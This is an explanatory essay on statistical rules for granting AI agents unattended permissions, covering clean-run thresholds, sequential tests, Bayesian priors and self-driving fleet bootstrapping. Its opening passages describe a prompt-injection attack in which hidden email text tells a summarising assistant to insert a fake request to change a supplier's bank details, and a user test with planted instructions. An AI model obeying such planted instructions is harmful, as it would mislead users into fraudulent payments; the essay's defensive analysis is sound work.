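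Heaton cites an example from the security firm Malwarebytes, which drew on research by Barracuda. A phishing email contained text that was invisible to a person but readable by software. The hidden text included an instruction for an assistant summarising the email to add a fake priority task to the summary, asking the user to change a supplier's bank details. This attack works even on an agent in read-only mode, because the fake task only has to appear in the summary and the user makes the payment herself. Heaton's remedy is a rule that nobody acts on an assistant's suggestion about payments without checking the original message, where the request would not be visible.

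The 20 clean drafts are no evidence that the agent resists planted instructions. Let *s* be the probability that a planted instruction succeeds when the agent reads it. If the agent reads *k* such instructions, it resists them all with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*. The user's correspondents planted none, so *k* is zero and this probability is 1 whatever *s* is. The upper bound on *s* therefore stays at 100%, however many friendly emails she adds.

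A longer trial on real mail might include an attack by chance. If one email in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, a trial of 200 emails has an 82% chance of containing none. If the trial does contain one and the agent ignores it, the upper bound on *s* falls only from 100% to 95%.

Rare attacks also hardly affect the average failure rate. If one email in 1,000 is hostile and 10% of attacks succeed, attacks succeed through only one email in 10,000. But someone who gets 50 emails a day receives about 18 hostile ones a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The harm then depends on what the agent can do. If it can only write drafts, the user may find a strange one in her folder, but if it can send email, it may have sent her mail to the attacker before she notices.

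The one-in-1,000 figure is unreliable because attackers decide how much hostile mail to send. The frequency of Yue's long sessions depended on the size of her mailbox, not on how well the agent handled them. But an attacker who finds wording that works on a popular agent has good reason to send it to as many of that agent's users as possible, so the share of hostile mail could rise because the agent is vulnerable.

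The user can run a small test by sending herself 20 emails from a second account with harmless planted instructions, such as a request to end the summary with a certain word or to send a copy to her other address. If even one works, the agent shouldn't send mail unattended. If all 20 fail, the formula gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the success rate, but only for attacks like the ones she thought of, and a professional attacker will think of better ones. Developers can test against much larger collections of attacks, which makes their figures more informative than hers, but those figures also apply only to attacks like the ones tested.

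Restricting whom the agent can email protects the user more. Allowing it only to reply does little, because an attacker who emails the agent would get the reply. A fixed list of recipients, such as close colleagues, prevents this if the software enforces it. An attacker would then need to get into a colleague's account or trick the user herself.

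## The rule of ten clean approvals, and how many a given risk requires

A user who has restricted what her agent can reach must still decide how many clean runs to see before she stops approving each action. Ten is a common choice. In September 2026, Rohit Taneja and Travis Weber pointed out in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that nobody had derived that number, and that an agent with ten clean approvals could still fail a quarter of the time. They propose that the user first choose the failure rate she can accept, then calculate the number of runs from it.

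Both work for Pheo, the company that develops and sells the control system they describe. They disclose this, and they tested no competing product. Anyone can check their arithmetic by hand, though, and they say openly what their rule doesn't guarantee.

### A separate record for each kind of action

The system is a gate between a coding agent and the things it can change. Before the agent runs a command or clicks a button, software with no AI model assigns the action to one of 33 classes, such as writing documentation, changing business logic or reading credentials. A ledger keeps a separate count for each class on each resource. For an email agent, the equivalent would be one count for archiving newsletters in a private mailbox and another for answering clients from a work address.

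The gate holds each action until the user approves or rejects it. An approval adds one to the count for that class of action on that resource, and a rejection resets the count to zero. Once the count reaches a threshold, the agent may take that class of action on that resource without asking. All other actions still need approval each time.

In 13 of the 33 classes, no number of clean approvals leads to promotion. These classes include running code fetched from the internet, deploying software, deleting repositories and making irreversible commitments on a website. Taneja and Weber argue that a clean record can't make an unrecoverable action recoverable.

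The software enforces these 13 exclusions, but it doesn't yet use the calculated thresholds. It applies a single threshold to the other 20 classes, and the default is ten, which its makers argue is too low. They admit this in the paper, but Pheo's product page has a table of "Clean runs required" for different classes, which a buyer would naturally take for a description of the product. The table also lists deployments at 598 clean runs, although the paper puts them among the actions that the agent can never take unattended.

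### From a tolerance to a number of runs

The rule runs the earlier formula for the upper bound in reverse. The user puts in her tolerance and gets *N*, the number of clean runs she needs:

*N* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − tolerance), rounded up

For a tolerance of 10%, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(0.9) is −0.105. The quotient is 28.4, so the user needs 29 clean runs.

| Tolerance | Clean runs required | Suggested classes for a coding agent |
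|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Documentation, tests, reading, managing issues |
| 5% | 59 | Ordinary shell commands, boilerplate code, screen interaction |
| 2% | 149 | Business logic, dependencies, ordinary merges, typed input |
| 0.5% | 598 | None (an example of a stricter choice) |
| 0% | No number is enough | The 13 excluded classes |

Ten clean runs don't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. The table requires 3 to 15 times as many clean runs, depending on the class. The email user's 20 clean drafts fall short of even the lowest requirement.

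The tolerances are suggestions, and Taneja and Weber have not surveyed what people would choose. The zero tolerance in the last row is also a policy choice. It gives no finite number of approvals because the formula then divides by ln(1), which is 0. A user who approves every deployment herself doesn't achieve a failure rate of zero either, because she will sometimes approve a bad one.

### What resets do to the guarantee

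The 5% in the formula applies to a single attempt at a clean streak. An agent that fails 10% of the time has just under a 5% chance of getting through its first 29 runs cleanly. But the ledger resets the count to zero after a rejection, and the agent can try again as many times as it needs. With enough attempts, any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually complete the required streak, however long, and be promoted.

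For an agent with failure rate *p*, the average number of reviewed actions before the first streak of *N* clean ones is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*) / (*p* × (1 − *p*)^*N*)

An agent that fails a quarter of the time needs about 67 reviews on average to get ten approvals in a row, and the user rejects about 17 of its actions along the way. It has a 79% chance of being promoted within 100 reviews. The user could therefore reject a quarter of an agent's proposals for weeks, then let it act alone after one lucky streak.

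| True failure rate | Average reviews to reach 10 in a row | Average reviews to reach 29 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 34 |
| 5% | 13 | 69 |
| 10% | 19 | 202 |
| 25% | 67 | about 16,800 |

A longer streak is much more effective at keeping bad agents out, but it only delays borderline ones. Taneja and Weber give the same formula and the figure of 202 reviews, which they treat as the work the rule requires of the user. They think several hundred approvals are plausible for frequent, harmless actions but too many for rare ones. However, their figure is for an agent that fails at exactly the tolerated rate, an agent the rule is supposed to stop. A good agent needs far fewer reviews to be promoted, so 202 is better read as the average number of reviews before a borderline agent is promoted.

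A limit on total failures fixes the rule. Engineers testing whether a machine starts reliably use such a limit: they accept the machine after a set number of successful starts in a row, unless it fails too often first. If the user ends the trial at the third rejection, an agent that fails 10% of the time has three attempts at a clean streak and a 13% chance of reaching 29 approvals in a row. Raising the threshold to 39 brings that chance back below 5%.

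### Fixed-length and sequential tests

In a fixed-length test, the user decides in advance how many runs to do and how many failures to allow. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) describes such a plan as a pair of numbers, (*n*, *c*). The agent passes if it fails at most *c* times in *n* runs. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) calls a plan with *c* at zero zero-failure testing. This is the same as the ledger's rule with one attempt. Allowing a failure or two makes the trial longer, but a good agent is less likely to fail it through bad luck.

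| Failures allowed | Runs for a 10% tolerance | Runs for a 5% tolerance | Chance that an agent failing 1% of the time passes the 10% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 98% |

The user has to keep to her plan. If she looks at the result after every run and extends the trial whenever she is disappointed, she gives the agent extra attempts, as the resets do. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise warns that people who monitor a trial release need either a procedure designed for repeated looks or stopping rules set beforehand.

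A sequential test is such a procedure. The user picks a failure rate she would find unacceptable, say 10%, and one that she would be happy with, say 1%. She keeps a score that starts at 1. After each run, she multiplies it by the probability of the result for the good agent divided by its probability for the bad one:

- after a clean run, 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1
- after a failure, 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1

She promotes the agent if the score reaches 20 and ends the trial if it falls to 1/20.

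For an agent that fails 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1, which is exactly 1. Its score starts at 1 and stays there on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the trial runs and however often she checks. The chance is smaller for worse agents.

An agent that makes no mistakes gets to 20 after 32 runs, only three more than in the fixed-length test. Each failure adds about 24 clean runs to that total, whereas in the ledger a failure would erase the agent's whole record. Two failures in the first 18 runs end the trial, so an agent that fails a quarter of the time is rejected after about eight runs on average. One that fails 1% of the time passes at least 95% of the time and needs about 40 runs. Both kinds of test reject most agents that fail 5% of the time, even though that rate is within the tolerance, because a trial of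 this length can't reliably distinguish 5% from 10%.

The email user's 20 clean drafts give a score of 6.7, which is neither a pass nor a fail. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) makes "inconclusive" a formal third verdict for such cases. The software helps developers check whether a change has made an agent worse. Detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs in a fixed-length test, and sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78% in experiments with five models.

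The user also doesn't have to guess the good agent's failure rate correctly. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tried a closely related test with many settings. The worst setting made the test 28 times slower than the best one, but no setting wrongly certified a system more than 4.71% of the time, against a limit of 5%.

### Correlated runs

Taneja and Weber concede that their thresholds are minimums, because an agent's repeated actions on one resource are correlated. Experiments with repeated runs suggest that these thresholds can be much too low.

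The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, written ρ. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to the agent's inconsistency on the same task. If ρ is 1, the agent always gets the same result on the same task, and repeating it teaches the user nothing. If ρ is 0, a repeat is as informative as a new task. For *n* runs made up of groups of *k* repeats, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

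*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge each answer in a set ten times. On the half of the material with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, tested agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools, and found ρ between 0.304 and 0.774. At those values, 20 repeats of one task give as much information as 1.3 to 3 independent runs, and even unlimited repeats would give no more than 3.3 runs' worth.

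*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this kind of consistency as desirable, and it usually is. But the more consistent an agent is, the less a user learns from giving it the same task again.

Suppose the email user has 30 clean replies, five in each of six threads, and ρ is 0.3. The 30 replies provide about as much evidence as 14 independent ones, so the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 20% instead of 9.5%. The 0.3 is a guess, but mistakes do tend to recur within a thread, because an agent that has misunderstood what a client wants will probably do so in every reply. She would learn more from 30 replies in 30 threads. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with 400 runs and typical variation between tasks, trying 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than trying ten tasks 40 times each.

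The sequential test doesn't remove this problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues are right, strictly speaking, that their test doesn't assume that runs are independent, but it does assume that an unacceptable agent has at least a 10% chance of failing on the next run, whatever has happened so far. That may be false within one thread, because after four good replies the fifth will probably be good too, even if the agent would fail in the next thread.

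Correlated failures also limit the value of having a second agent check the work. In the same study, two copies of one model worked through 6,000 tasks in sequence and failed 39% and 37% of them. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15% of the tasks, but both failed on 36%. Of the tasks that at least one copy failed, both failed 90%. That share was still 79% when the second agent was a model from a different company. Some of this overlap could come from the first agent's mistakes spoiling the second's input, but copies that never saw each other's work also tended to fail together. An approval by another copy of the agent should therefore not count as a clean run.

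*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that a longer clean record can reduce confidence in software. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor of safety-critical software who is fairly confident in it before testing but has some doubt that the test results are independent. As clean results accumulate, her confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 first rises and then falls, because a very long clean record suggests that the test cases are too easy or that failures are going unnoticed. A few isolated failures can even raise her confidence, since they are evidence against those explanations.

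This worst-case calculation gives the assessor's doubts the least favourable form that fits her stated beliefs, so a real assessor may not lose confidence in the same way. But the practical point also applies to email. After 300 drafts without a mistake, the user should check whether she would still notice one.

### Records made under review

Taneja and Weber consider selection a more serious problem than correlation. The ledger counts only actions that a person has approved, but after promotion the agent acts without that approval. The record therefore reflects the combined performance of the agent and its reviewer, when the user needs to know how the agent performs without her review.

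How much this matters depends on what she did as a reviewer. The record reflects the errors she caught, because each rejection resets the count. If she approved 29 replies in a row without changing a word, and would have noticed any mistake, then the agent did write 29 good replies in a row. But the record can be misleading if she missed errors or helped the agent. If she catches only half of the errors, an agent that fails 10% of the time appears to fail 5% of the time, and she needs 59 clean runs instead of 29 to show that the true rate is below 10%. If she corrected a recipient before approving, or redirected the agent earlier in the session, the success was partly due to her.

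Three months earlier, the same two people had proposed a different rule in *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026). It divides an agent's output into windows of equal length and measures the share that a person had to correct in each. The agent can be promoted only if its correction rate is below a set limit and lower than it was three windows before, and a person explicitly authorises the promotion. Read literally, this rule can never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its rate can't fall. The ledger's simple count avoids this problem, but the explicit authorisation is worth keeping because it gives the user an occasion to ask whether the record covers what the agent is about to do.

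Weber and Taneja also warn that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend planting errors from time to time to find out which. Someone else, or the software, has to plant them, or the reviewer will know where to look. By the same arithmetic that applies to the agent, a reviewer who catches all of ten planted errors could still be missing 25.9% of the agent's errors.

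### Many actions and many classes

A tolerance is a failure rate per action, so the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of actions an agent takes unattended. At a rate of 0.5%, which takes 598 clean runs to demonstrate, an agent taking 1,000 actions will fail five times on average and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. For a 95% chance of no failures in 1,000 actions, the rate would have to be about 0.005%. Demonstrating that would take about 58,000 clean runs, or 58 for each action covered.

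Taneja and Weber therefore advise working backwards from the number of failures a user would accept over a given period. If her agent sends 200 messages a month and she would accept one bad message a month, her tolerance is 0.5%. If she would accept one a week, it is about 2%, and 149 clean runs are enough.

Each promotion could also be a mistake. In the paper's example, an operator with 100 separate counts should expect about five wrong promotions and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. These figures assume that the agent fails at exactly the tolerated rate in all 100 cases and gets one attempt at each. The real number may be much lower if the agent often does better than the tolerance, since promoting it in those cases is no mistake. Unlimited resets may raise the number in cases where the agent does worse. A user with ten action classes can keep the overall risk of a wrong promotion to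 about 5%, with one attempt per class, by replacing the 0.05 in the formula with 0.005. For a 10% tolerance, this raises the requirement from 29 clean runs to 51.

### Evidence from before the trial

So far, the trial has been the only evidence. A Bayesian calculation also includes what the user had reason to believe beforehand. She can express that belief as a Beta distribution, a curve over possible failure rates with two parameters, *a* and *b*. It works much as if she had already seen *a* failures and *b* clean runs. After *n* more runs with *s* failures, the expected failure rate is

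(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

If she considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, *a* and *b* are both 1. This uniform prior gave the earlier figure of 1/22 after 20 clean drafts. If she has good reason to expect a rate near 1%, she might use Beta(1,99) instead.

| | Uniform prior | Beta(1,99) prior |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failure rate before the trial | 50% | 1% |
| After 20 clean runs | 1/22, or 4.5% | 1/120, or 0.8% |
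| 95% upper limit after 20 clean runs | 13.3% | 2.5% |
| Expected rate if a 21st run fails | 8.7% | 1.7% |

In a trial this short, the outcome depends largely on the prior. Both columns use the same 20 drafts, but the estimates differ by a factor of more than five. With the Beta(1,99) prior, the upper limit was already 3% before the trial began, so a user with a tolerance of 5% would have promoted the agent without watching any runs.

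The source of the prior therefore matters. Balakrishnan, Koutras and Milienos (2013), in *Some binary start-up demonstration tests and associated inferential methods*, show how to estimate a Beta distribution from the results of a series of start-up tests. A developer could do something similar with the records of many users, but a low failure rate in other people's mailboxes may not hold in a given user's. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats evidence from a test environment as specific to that environment unless someone has stated the conditions under which it transfers. It also separates evidence of good analysis from evidence of safe action. Summer Yue's weeks with her toy inbox would have produced a favorable but misleading prior for her real inbox.

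A Beta prior could also replace the ledger's resets. A rejection would then raise the expected failure rate without erasing the earlier record. Taneja and Weber mention this option but prefer a count that anyone can replay from the list of decisions. In a spreadsheet, the formula above is hardly more difficult than counting, and it uses all the evidence.

Failures move the estimate much more than clean runs do. With the Beta(1,99) prior, one failure after 20 clean runs doubles the expected rate, and it would take about 120 more clean runs to halve it again. The same is true without a prior. If an agent fails once in five runs, the user can rule out failure rates below about 1% with 95% confidence, because an agent that good would get through five runs without a failure more than 95% of the time. She would need 299 clean runs to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%. If her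 tolerance is strict, a handful of runs can therefore give her enough evidence to reject an agent, but not to approve one. If she can tolerate a failure rate of 10%, one failure in five runs is only weak evidence against the agent, because an agent with that rate has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs.

### When a review costs more than it saves

All these calculations need a tolerance, which can be set by comparing the cost of reviewing an action, *c*, with the loss if an error gets through, *L*. Assume for the moment that review catches every error. Reviewing an action then costs *c*, and leaving it to the agent costs *p* × *L* on average, so leaving it to the agent is cheaper if *p* is below *c* / *L*.

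Suppose a review takes 20 seconds and the user values her time at $30 an hour. Each review then costs her about 17 cents.

| Loss from one error | Break-even failure rate | Clean runs to get the upper bound below it | Cost of those reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 3.3% | 89 | $15 |
| $2,000 | 0.008% | about 36,000 | about $6,000 |

The reviews in the trial always cost about three times the loss from one error, since the number of runs is roughly 3 × *L* / *c*. That is reasonable for the $5 error, especially as she would have reviewed those messages anyway. For the $2,000 error, the trial would take almost ten years at ten messages a day, so in practice she will go on approving such messages for as long as she uses the agent. The result is the same as never promoting that class, but she doesn't have to claim that her tolerance is zero.

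Requiring 89 runs is cautious because it puts the upper bound on the failure rate, rather than the expected rate, below the break-even point. When errors are cheap and frequent, the expected rate is the better guide because her yearly cost depends on the average. That rate falls to 3.3% after 28 clean runs with a uniform prior, and starts below 3.3% with a Beta(1,99) prior. When one error could cost her $2,000, she has more reason to use the upper bound, because she may not be able to absorb the loss and keep going until her costs average out.

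Real reviewers miss some errors. If she catches half of them, review prevents only half of the losses, because the errors she misses do the same damage whether she reviews or not. The break-even failure rate therefore doubles to 6.7%. But her record also shows only half of the agent's failures, so the two effects cancel and she still needs 89 clean runs.

A class that mixes cheap and expensive errors needs more clean runs than one with only cheap errors. Suppose 99 out of 100 mistakes in outgoing mail cost $5 each and the other costs $2,000. The average loss per mistake is then about $25, the break-even rate is 0.67%, and she needs 447 clean runs before the agent may send any mail unattended. If the expensive mistakes all happen in mail to clients, she can put that mail in a separate class and keep approving it, and mail to colleagues then needs only 89 clean runs.

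## Growing a self-driving fleet on its own safety record

Makers of self-driving cars have the problem of the $2,000 error on a much larger scale. In the United States, there are about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the same rule of three, a company needs about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its car does no worse than the average driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, put Waymo's total at just over 20 million miles after years of testing.

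Evidence from before the road tests reduces the number of test miles needed, but not by enough. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, consider engineers who are already 90% sure that their car is 100 times safer than the average driver. They would still need 69 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that it is at least as safe as the average driver, which means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. A clean record raises the odds very slowly because a car only slightly worse than average would also go many millions of miles without a death.

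### A promise for a limited period

Bishop and colleagues, who study software reliability at City, University of London, therefore calculate something more modest, the probability that a fleet will have no mishap over a limited future period, such as the next year. A mishap can be a death, any accident or a breach of set safety limits, depending on what the company wants to avoid. If the probability of having no mishap is high enough, the company runs the fleet for that period. Each period without a mishap lengthens the record, which can justify a longer period or a larger fleet. The researchers call this confidence bootstrapping.

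The confidence horizon is the largest amount of future operation for which the probability of no mishap stays at the required level. For a fleet without a mishap so far, it is a multiple of past operation:

confidence horizon = *k* × past operation

If *k* is 5, a fleet that has run for 100 vehicle-months without a mishap can run for another 500. The value of *k* depends on how much confidence the company requires and how much it had before the first vehicle went into service.

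### The worst case behind a clean record

Any such forecast needs a prior, but a Beta prior assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, which is more than most people can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the part of the prior that a person can justify and uses the worst case for the rest. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the procedure as updating every prior that fits the available evidence and keeping the worst result.

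The fleet calculation uses a version from *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013). Here is that version for the email user's 20 clean drafts.

She first states *P*, the probability she would have given before the trial that the agent is practically fault-free. If she gives even odds, *P* is 0.5, and the other 0.5 is the probability that the agent has a real failure rate. She assumes nothing about how high that rate is. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the worst case puts all of the remaining probability on a single failure rate, *q*.

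A fault-free agent always gets through *n* runs, while a faulty one does so with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that the next *m* runs will also be clean:

(*P* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *q*)^(*n* + *m*)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *q*)^*n*)

The last step is to find the *q* that makes this chance smallest. The results below are for 20 past runs and 20 future ones.

| Failure rate of a faulty agent | Chance that the agent is faulty, after 20 clean runs | Chance that a faulty agent fails in the next 20 | Chance that the next 20 are clean |
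|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| 4.3% | 29.3% | 58.6% | 82.8% |
| 1% | 45.0% | 18.2% | 91.8% |
| 0.1% | 49.5% | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The worst case is an agent that fails on about 4.3% of runs. It has a 41% chance of getting through the trial and is then more likely than not to fail in the next 20 runs. An agent that fails much more often would almost certainly have failed during the trial, and one that fails much less often probably won't fail in the next 20 runs. So if the user would have given even odds beforehand, the chance that her next 20 drafts are clean is at least 2 × (√2 − 1), or about 82.8%, whatever a faulty agent's failure rate.

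This agrees with the published results. Strigini and Povyakalo give "above 80%" for a car system with even odds, one failure-free year behind it and a second year ahead. Bishop and colleagues list the priors needed for various values of *k*. Their figures, converted to a record of 20 clean runs, are as follows:

| Further actions after 20 clean runs | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
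|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 12 | 56% | 75% | 94% |
| 20 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 100 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

If the user starts with even odds, the 20 runs give her 95% confidence about only the next four actions. To be that confident about 2,000 actions, she would have to be about as sure before the trial, because the 20 runs add almost nothing.

Other assumptions give very different forecasts from the same 20 drafts. A uniform prior gives 21/41, or 51%, because it assigns almost no probability to an agent that practically never fails. Treating the upper bound of 13.9% as the agent's true failure rate gives only 5%. Bishop and colleagues consider this kind of forecast needlessly pessimistic.

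Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a prior that seems cautious can make the forecast too optimistic. The prior gives some probability to a fault-free system and spreads the rest evenly over all failure rates, so a faulty system fails on half its runs on average. Few systems that bad would survive 20 runs, so the clean trial nearly rules them out. With even odds on a fault-free agent, the forecast risk of a failure in the next 20 runs is 2%, compared with 17% in the worst case.

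The worst case also depends on the question. At the 4.3% failure rate, the agent has a 29.3% chance of being faulty after the trial, but the table has figures of up to 49.5% at lower failure rates. A conservative estimate of how likely the user's agent is to be faulty therefore requires a new search for the worst case.

No agent that writes email has a failure rate of exactly zero, but the method doesn't require that. If "practically fault-free" means at most one failure in 1,000 actions, the user multiplies her result by 0.999^20, or 98%, to cover 20 future actions. This lowers the 82.8% to 81.2%. For 1,000 future actions, the factor would be 37%, so "practically fault-free" needs a much stricter definition over a long period.

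### From five vehicles to a fleet

Bishop and colleagues apply the method to a hypothetical vehicle for a closed site, such as a heavy truck in an open mine. They require 95% confidence of no mishap and assume a prior of 92%, which makes *k* equal to 5. Five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, for a total of 120 vehicle-months, so the horizon is 600 vehicle-months.

A fleet of five vehicles would take ten years to use up those 600 vehicle-months. But the manufacturer now starts adding ten vehicles a month, which shortens this horizon to ten months. The horizon lengthens again as the larger fleet adds to the record. A manufacturer that finds ten months too short can add three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, so that the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

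When a fleet grows at a constant rate from the start, its total operation increases with the square of time. The horizon in calendar time is then √(*k* + 1) − 1 times the period since the start. With *k* at 5, a year without a mishap covers about the next year and five months, however many vehicles the factory adds each month. But the horizon changes if the growth rate does. For example, if the company opens a second, identical production line after five years, the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 5.8.

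Another example uses a weaker prior, for cars on public roads. The decision maker is 80% confident that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence of no accident during testing, which makes *k* equal to 3. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. The fleet has then driven 13 vehicle-months and has a horizon of 39 vehicle-months, enough for the nine cars to continue for 4.3 months.

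### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks such schemes expose the public to undue risk. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the summary of a talk, he rejects both bootstrapping from test mileage and "probably perfect" arguments, which rest on a prior belief that the system has no dangerous faults. He objects to releasing software updates in phases for the same reason.

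The consumer car example supports him. Each extension of the tests carries a risk of at most about 10%, but the company extends them three times. The extensions total 51 vehicle-months, and the worst-case risk of at least one accident during them is about 18%. There is no safety record before the first month, so the only guarantee is the 80% prior, which leaves a risk of up to 20%. Growing in stages therefore hardly reduces the chance that a flawed car will eventually hurt someone.

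Growing the fleet in stages limits how much harm a flaw causes. If the company stops at the first accident, a flaw that shows up with nine cars on the road may injure one person. The same flaw in 10,000 cars could injure many before anyone worked out the cause. That is a good reason to grow in stages, but it still exposes other road users to a risk they never agreed to. Koopman and Widen argue that a car isn't safe just because it is safer than a human driver. Among other conditions, the car must not transfer risk from some people to others, even if the total risk falls.

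Koopman would rather bootstrap on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to operate. Bishop and colleagues describe a related approach of his, in which developers keep updating their estimate of safety from the accidents and warning signs, such as near misses, that occur in operation. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) combine road testing with engineering rigor, operational feedback and a transparent safety culture.

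The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because without good engineering evidence the prior *P* is low and the horizon is short. But a company eager to launch has an incentive to overestimate *P*, and a few months of clean driving will do little to correct the error. The formula also doesn't determine how much risk a company may impose on strangers, so Koopman's objection still holds on that point.

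### When the calculation applies

Bishop and colleagues set several conditions. The probability of a mishap must stay the same across the past record and the future period, so neither the vehicle nor the way people use it may change. The future trips must also resemble the past ones. Summer driving doesn't represent winter driving well, and a single test car can't sample every region where the later fleet will drive. Trips don't have to be strictly independent, since independence is an acceptable approximation when mishaps are rare.

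The safety record must also contain no mishaps. One failure proves that the system isn't fault-free, and confidence in its future collapses. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because engineers who see a supposedly faultless product fail will normally withdraw it and look for the cause. But a large fleet of consumer cars can't meet this requirement forever. Even if the cars meet a target of one accident in 100 million kilometres, the fleet has a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance in its first 70 million. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for the early life of such cars, and for the whole life of vehicles on closed sites.

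Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to records with a few failures. Their method has to assume a minimum failure rate, because even perfect software can't prevent a tyre from bursting on the motorway. The record should also distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that count a safety monitor's failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. A user who notes "two failures" for her email agent has a similar problem if one was a clumsy sentence and the other a wrong recipient.

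The hardest condition to meet is a defensible prior. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest it could come from the record of earlier products from the same development process, or from checks known to catch a high share of all faults. Neither offers certainty, since an earlier product may contain a fault that has not yet caused a failure. Carefully developed systems have also turned out to have serious faults. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first control system of the Ariane 5, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

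They think a substantial probability of zero faults is plausible only for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes when an obstacle gets too close, and not for the machine-learning software that drives a car in traffic. The same distinction is useful for a personal agent. If the failure in question is mail to someone outside a fixed list, and ordinary software checks every recipient, a prior of 90% may be reasonable. If it is a false promise in the text, the language model is the only safeguard, and even a prior of 50% seems high. Lowering the prior from 50% to 10% reduces the worst-case chance that the next 20 drafts are clean from 83% to 48%. The user also can't use the first 20 clean drafts to justify a higher prior, because the formula already counts them.

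Other people's records can inform the prior estimate, but they describe an average. In *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) separates a fleet's average safety from a particular car's and accounts for the cars' operating conditions.

### What an earlier record is worth after an update

The calculation assumes an unchanged system, but developers update both cars and agents often. Zhao and colleagues treat thoroughly retraining a component, or moving to another country, as changing the failure rate. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, notes that existing guidelines allow evidence from before a change but don't specify how much weight to give it. An assessor may therefore throw away years of useful experience or trust it too much.

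*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) gives a limit on how much weight the old version's record can carry. Suppose an assessor needs to know whether the new version's failure rate is below a required level. At the moment of the change, the old record can raise her confidence in this only as far as her confidence that the change did no harm. If she is 80% sure of that, even a billion clean runs of the old version can't guarantee more than 80% confidence in the new one. Any further confidence has to come from clean runs of the new version.

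Suppose the email user's old agent had a very long clean record, and she wants to be 95% sure that the new one fails less than 5% of the time. If she is 80% sure before any new runs that the update did no harm, her odds are 4 to 1, and she needs 19 to 1. In the worst case, a harmful update would make the agent fail 5% of the time, so each clean run multiplies her odds by 1 / 0.95. She needs 31 clean runs to reach 19 to 1.

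| Confidence that the update did no harm | Clean runs needed after the update |
|---|---|
| 50% | 58 |
| 80% | 31 |
| 90% | 15 |
| 95% | 0 |

At even odds, the old record saves her almost no runs, because an agent with no history needs 59 clean runs in the fixed-length test. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) combines earlier records with a prior belief that the system is free of faults. It found that evidence from before a change can help substantially, especially while there is little experience with the new version, and that how much it helps depends on how strongly analysis shows that the change did no harm.

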